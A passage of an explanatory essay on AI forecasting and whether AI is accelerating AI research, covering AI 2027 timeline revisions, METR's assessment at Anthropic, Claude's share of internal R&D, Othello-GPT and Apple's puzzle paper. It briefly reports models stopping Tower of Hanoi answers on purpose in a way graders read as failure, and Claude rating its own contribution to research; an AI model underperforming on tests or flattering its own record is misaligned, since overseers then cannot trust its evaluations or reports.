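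Kurzweil judged his own predictions far more favorably. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and rated 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94 percent. On another count he gave himself 127 out of 147. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the volunteers' results, suggests that the gap may have innocent causes. Vague predictions can be read generously or strictly, and if readers misunderstand what Kurzweil meant, the version they test will usually turn out false. Even so, Kurzweil can't learn much from his record if he finds almost no mistakes in it.

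Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's trend lines for computing deserve more trust than his judgment. His wider law, which puts computers and biological evolution on one accelerating schedule, is much less plausible because a single meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who had endorsed it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

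Since 2025, most errors have instead been underestimates of AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI experts, the public, company leaders and "superforecasters," people with outstanding records of predicting world events. It also included Todd's own forecasts, most of which had predicted faster progress than average.

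| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
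| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The estimate of 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The event they were predicting happened less than two years later, nearly three decades earlier than estimated. Todd himself had given only a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

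Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a model that seems to be barely improving can be close to a large jump.

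Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. This counts against the charge that their predictions were a sales pitch, because the people with the strongest motive to exaggerate came closer to the truth than neutral experts did.

These results cover a short period and concern scores, revenue and mathematics rather than an intelligence explosion. They also fit a view Todd already held, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies may turn out too high.

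### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed, and its team has left an unusually detailed record of the changes. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had later medians. They kept the 2027 date partly because "it would be annoying to change," and Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

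A most likely year and a median can differ. Someone might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028, because the remaining chance is spread over decades. Newspapers did not preserve this distinction. When the group published a new model in December 2025, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity." The AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. But the organization had put the year in the scenario's title. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the fixed date of von Foerster's doomsday was so unforgettable that it "pulled the analysis along with it,"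 and the year in the title had the same effect here.

The reply also lists past forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The table gives their median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions, and the April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

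| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.5 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 | About mid-2033 |

Between the end of 2022 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his date back by slightly more time than had passed, which is the pattern the skeptics describe. Over the whole period, though, both men moved their dates much closer. They also revised their forecasts in response to new evidence. Lifland shortened his in 2022 after AI did better on two tests than he had expected. Both men shortened theirs in April 2026 because coding agents were improving faster than they had thought.

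Others wavered too. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode recorded that January, described how short forecasts spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the end of the year, people's predicted dates were later than they had been before those models appeared. Judging by Todd's figures, many of them had lost confidence just before progress outpaced their predictions.

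The group also grades the scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One reply was that AI companies' revenue, a sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

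On 10 November 2026 the group changed its forecast sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system able to replace a company's entire staff of human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of this before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

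Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster than it would be without AI's help, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. Their new forecasts used several methods, most of which extend recent trends, and gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

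The revision was much too large to be a routine postponement, but there are reasons for caution. The group wrote quickly, warned of possible errors, and was not sure why its model had failed. It also relied heavily on one report about one company. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the public version of that report omits the evidence for an important step, METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Other forecasters revised their dates too, but Mowshowitz notes that many did so in response to the same report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

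Within months, the group's estimates of how much AI was speeding up research had also gone from far behind *AI 2027* to ahead of it. Either AI's contribution to research grew extremely fast in 2026, or at least one of the group's estimates was badly wrong.

### What missed dates can show

If a forecaster has wrongly predicted superhuman AI "within a couple of years" several times, that is good evidence that their sense of how near it is is unreliable. The missed dates are much weaker evidence about whether superhuman AI will arrive.

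Suppose someone in 1960 gave even odds that an intelligence explosion would never happen and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the years from 1961 to 2100. If none has happened by the end of 2026, 66 of those 140 years have passed, and that person should be about 65 percent sure that it never will. Yet the chance of an explosion in the next year has risen from 0.36 to 0.47 percent, because the remaining 35 percent is spread over only 74 years. The even spread is arbitrary, but the example shows why decades of waiting can make people somewhat more doubtful that the event will ever happen without making it less likely to happen soon. The number of failed predictions makes no difference, because they all reflect the same fact, that the explosion hasn't happened yet.

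Old failures count against a new forecast only to the extent that it relies on the same method. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can predict fairly well when steady work will solve a problem, but hardly at all when the solution needs an unexpected insight, as with the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that had then been open for over 150 years. The forecasters of the 1960s were waiting for insights without knowing which ones they needed. Today's forecasters can extend years of measurements and check their interim predictions every few months, which gives them feedback that earlier experts lacked. They may still be wrong if automating research requires an insight nobody has had. But that uncertainty can also make forecasts too late. Researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a major mathematical result saw it arrive sooner.

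Reputation would not have helped much in picking the right forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues considered whom a sensible person should have believed in the early years of AI. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop included the founder of information theory and the designer of an important early computer. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They had a careful plan and the best qualifications available, but those problems took decades. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no computing background, turned out to be more accurate, though he too was overconfident.

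A motive is even weaker evidence. Altman would have reason to announce a singularity whether or not one had begun, so his announcement alone should persuade nobody, and his motive cannot show that he is wrong. His motive is a reason to disregard his impressions and ask for measurements that people with no commercial interest can check. The same standard applies to critics, who have reputations to protect.

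## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

The evaluation group METR has come closer than anyone else outside an AI company to measuring the feedback loop. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal benchmark scores, staffing figures and records of computing and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true multiple might be closer to 1.3 or 3.

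### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, which test the skills he thinks matter most for starting a feedback loop.

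According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

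The scores include models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date these models by the day most employees got access to them. Including them makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can still make that argument.

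METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably had more influence when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life." Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

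Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, but it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The published scores give some support to the doubling, but the 80 percent figure is a judgment about evidence that readers can't see, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

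Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. In August the company said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed that point. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This is evidence against the view that AI companies always exaggerate, but Anthropic had a reason to stay below two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress," which the company crosses when AI plausibly doubles the pace. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated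 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had done so.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from a new training method later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale trial and error. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused another doubling on top of the one in 2024, the leading models would now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, but each company's rate of improvement has doubled only once.

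Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. The researchers fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with the change in 2024, because the agents were too weak then.

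METR partly agrees, since its assessment attributes much of the change in late 2025 to something other than AI. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since. A new training method or a new coding assistant could each produce one lasting increase in speed, and the two would look alike on a graph of scores. The shape of the change is also uncertain. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well.

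Karthik Tadepalli raised a different objection. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but companies also use chips for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has every reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. He uses a model in which

software progress = labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

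If AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company also triples its research computing, software progress goes three times as fast. In that case, AI accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and the extra computing for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research computing.

The calculation assumes that extra chips always cost the same, but a company that wants more for research has to buy them or take them from training and customers. Tadepalli estimates that AI would get the full 80 percent if the cost of additional computing rose about two and a half times with each doubling. The split also depends partly on how the contributions are counted, since the company would have had less use for the extra chips without AI. Still, the distinction between AI and chips matters for an intelligence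 explosion, because Anthropic can run more copies of its models as soon as it improves them but can't get more chips that quickly.

### A share of tasks is not a speed-up

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude was leading about 26 percent of its AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the estimate as one of three measures that companies could report to the public. Many journalists put the number in their headlines, including Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

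The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of its internal AI R&D work"). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None reached full autonomy, but more than 90 percent were at least collaborations between people and AI. Claude was rating its own contribution, and no outsider has repeated the exercise. Even if the ratings are somewhat generous, a rise in the share of work Claude leads from under 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year is too large to dismiss.

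It still doesn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI takes over 80 hours of the work, which it finishes instantly. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project can go at most five times as fast. If AI instead needed a quarter of the old time for its part, the project would take 40 hours and go only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as people did,

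speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s).

Progress also doesn't speed up as much as researchers do, because they need chips for experiments and some progress comes from larger training runs. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experimental computing matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. The table is based on her model and on the assumption that better software normally accounts for half of all progress.

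| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Largest speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 4.5 times | 2.7 times |

Cotra follows the same steps in reverse. If AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before, and researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Because they are also using up the easy improvements sooner, she estimates that they are now working about ten times as fast. She compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

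A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26 percent. Even if Claude did that share of the work instantly, people would have to do the remaining 74 percent more than seven times as fast as before. Claude's share may have grown since July, and a quarter of the tasks need not mean a quarter of the hours. Tadepalli's account makes the figures easier to reconcile, because researchers would need to work only two to three times as fast if research computing grew in step with their productivity. For example, a project that used to take 100 hours would take 42, a speed-up of 2.4 times, if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly, halved the time for another 64 percent, and didn't help with the rest.

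Cotra supports her estimate with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People may also mean different things by "productive." Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain is worth as much to the company as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had produced a gain that large.

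Counts of code have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted and that the typical engineer was producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast.

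OpenAI's data on its own research are also open to opposite readings. In July it reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had risen a hundredfold. That could be a sign that automation is taking hold, though it measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they achieve. Skeptics put more weight on the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete reliably, which was far below the popular extrapolations and grew slowly between June and October. In September, before the last of those figures, Naam judged the feedback loop several times too weak to sustain itself, partly because of what OpenAI had published about its own research. The two sets of data can both be right, because agents that handle thousands of short tasks can save researchers a lot of time and still be unable to run a long project. METR found roughly this at Anthropic.

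### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The public version of the index includes other companies' models, so it can show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI considered this faster than the earlier trend. On 17 November it reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable.

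Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. Two companies reached the same level within days of each other, so the result is probably not an accident of how one company trains its models. But one record above a trend line is weak evidence of how fast scores will rise next. If the acceleration at Anthropic were general and lasting, the public index should eventually rise much faster than 14 points a year. The recent trend on METR's graph of the internal index is about 29 points a year.

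Measuring how much AI speeds up AI progress will get harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR in November and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also, in the words of the full title, "getting harder to measure." Once models answer nearly every question on a test, further improvement hardly raises the score. Flat scores could then mean either that progress has slowed or that the questions have become too easy.

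### Choosing experiments

If AI researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas, much of their progress depends on how well they choose the tests. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

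Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the leading model that month was about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

This is the most direct evidence against the view that extra AI researchers would be useless without extra chips. A company whose researchers get the same results from less than half the computing has, in effect, more than twice as many chips for experiments. The result also undercuts the common opinion that research judgment would be among the last skills AI acquires. But eight tasks are a small sample, and all were small enough for a person to attempt in a study. The expensive decisions at a leading company are about which methods will still work in a months-long training run, and *TasteVal*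 doesn't test those. It measures efficiency at one part of research, so even a large lead there is subject to the same arithmetic as any other automated task.

### Computing power and algorithms

A software explosion is possible only if better methods can produce large gains without more chips. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing these models took.

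This fits METR's conclusion that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also lowers the speed-up that AI would have to provide. If software supplies 80 percent of progress rather than half, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve 2.25 times as fast rather than three times. In Cotra's model, researchers would then have to work about five times as fast rather than nine. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is close to Tadepalli's point. A company may need few chips for the final training run because it already used many to work out how to do it.

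Kaplan also published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is hard to improve by practicing for particular benchmarks, so it would be a useful independent check on the indexes. However, it doesn't capture later trial-and-error training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

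Some gains that companies credit to algorithms may depend on scale, which would make estimates of r too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. He thinks the error is small because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, before the size of their training runs has changed much. He has asked companies to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

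### What 2027 could show

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. If models instead keep improving at twice the old rate through 2027, both sides will claim support. Skeptics could say that progress sped up once and then stayed at the new speed, as it did after 2024. Those who expect an explosion could reply that the speed-up has lasted even though ideas are getting harder to find.

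On the Epoch index, the old trend of 14 points a year would take the best score from 174 in November 2026 to about 188 a year later, and twice that pace would take it to about 202. A result near 188 would suggest that Anthropic's acceleration was temporary or never spread to the industry's best models. A score above 202, with larger gains in the second half of the year than in the first, would be much better evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. Economists such as Garicano and Imas would expect the opposite pattern, with fast early gains that then shrink, if ideas run out faster than AI can replace them.

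Comparing the share of automated work with the pace of progress would be more informative than either figure alone. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If Claude led 80 percent of the work but models were still improving only twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, the remaining human tasks or the supply of chips would be holding research back, as the skeptics predict. If models were improving three or four times as fast, the skeptics' objection would be much weaker.

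The cause of any acceleration will be harder to establish. If progress kept speeding up while a company's research computing grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for a software explosion. If progress sped up only where research computing also surged, Tadepalli's explanation would be more plausible, and growth would depend on how quickly companies can build data centers. Companies don't publish the figures needed to tell these cases apart, but Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down, and a lower pace would then not be evidence about the strength of the loop.

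One model that Lifland and colleagues adjusted to match METR's findings gives February 2027 as the median date for an AI system that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If Anthropic still depends on its researchers next summer, that will be evidence against the adjusted model but not yet against most of their other forecasts.

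## Do today's language models refute the parrot description?

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving doesn't depend on whether those models understand anything, but many people still treat understanding as the deciding question. In November 2026, after a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the post among the first reactions.

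The joke assumes that a stochastic parrot couldn't prove a theorem, a claim that doesn't appear in the 2021 paper. But people now use the phrase to make three separate claims: that a model trained only on text can't grasp meaning, that it has no model of the world the text describes, and that it can't produce new knowledge. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others.

### Meaning

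The claim about meaning is the hardest to test because it depends heavily on how meaning is defined. Bender and Koller define it as tied to something outside language, so by their definition a program that has only processed text can't have learned it, however well it writes.

Bender and Koller's prediction that such a program would fail a sufficiently sensitive test is easier to check, and their own example is out of date. GPT-2 gave no useful advice to someone facing a bear, but a current chatbot's advice is sensible. Bender and Koller could reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough, or that today's models also learn from images and from running code, which their argument exempted. Either reply is fair, but both make it harder to say what result would count against their argument.

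Eryk Salvaggio defends most of the 2021 paper but has a reservation about its phrase "without any reference to meaning." In *On Flocks*, a post on his blog Cybernetic Forests, he points out that fields define "meaning" differently, and that a language model does refer to meaning by some definitions in media studies. Experiments on language models will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to define a word.

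### What a network learned from lists of Othello moves

Researchers can test whether a model represents the world behind its training data if that world is small enough to inspect. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello as such a world. It cited Bender and Koller among those who thought learning to predict sequences was inherently limiting.

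In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change color. A disc's color therefore depends on later moves as well as on who placed it. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Each move was written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, which squares were neighbors, or what the rules were.

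After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorized the games, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This second network's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 percent.

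They then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained a "probe," a small program that learns to read information from another network's internal numbers, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, was wrong at least 20 percent of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

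A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a change in one square, such as from white to black. They then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the original predictions were judged against that board. The method worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a legal game, so the network could not have been recalling those positions from its training data.

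Later researchers strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works after all if it is trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All seven learned the layout of the board, using very similar features. In tests that used no labeled examples, accuracy reached 99 percent.

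These experiments refute the general claim that predicting sequences can't produce a model of whatever generated them. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, while ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often falsely. The data mattered even in Othello. A network trained on about 112,000 championship games, far fewer than the number of random games, predicted illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and the best probe of that network misread 9 percent of the board's squares.

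Today's language models do not refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning either. If their octopus listened to two people playing Othello by telegraph, it could work out the position of every disc without knowing what a disc is or that the players want to win.

### Apple's puzzles

If a model can only repeat solutions it has seen, it can't produce new knowledge. Many people took a June 2025 paper from Apple as proof that the leading models were limited in this way. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on increasingly hard versions of four puzzles.

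One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

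Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

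The most parrot-like result came from comparing two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that River Crossing examples were rarer on the web, so the model had seen fewer of them in training.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published a rebuttal within days, most of it written by Claude Opus. It made three main objections:

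1. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
2. Models may have stopped on purpose. When someone else reran the Tower of Hanoi test, models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. The automatic grading couldn't tell such a choice from an inability to solve the puzzle.
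3. Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in another form. Asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several of them wrote a correct one. Lawsen admitted to having run too few trials for good statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a later version of their paper but defended the conclusion. Models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, and with eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi they typically made their first mistake at about move 40, long before they ran out of space. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test reasoning, so they rejected the use of programs, which they compared to letting a student use software in a calculus exam. They also cited Searle's thought experiment about answering questions in Chinese from a rule book.

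In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish group (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that each side was partly right. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Once they removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, however, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

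These experiments are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures without tools. They don't show that the models could only repeat familiar solutions. Banning tools was reasonable in a test of unaided reasoning, but it makes the results less relevant to an intelligence explosion, because AI systems that do research can write and run programs, as human researchers do.

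### The Riemann hypothesis

The claim that language models can't produce new knowledge can no longer be defended. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, it states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line. If true, it puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs an unexpected insight.

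On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

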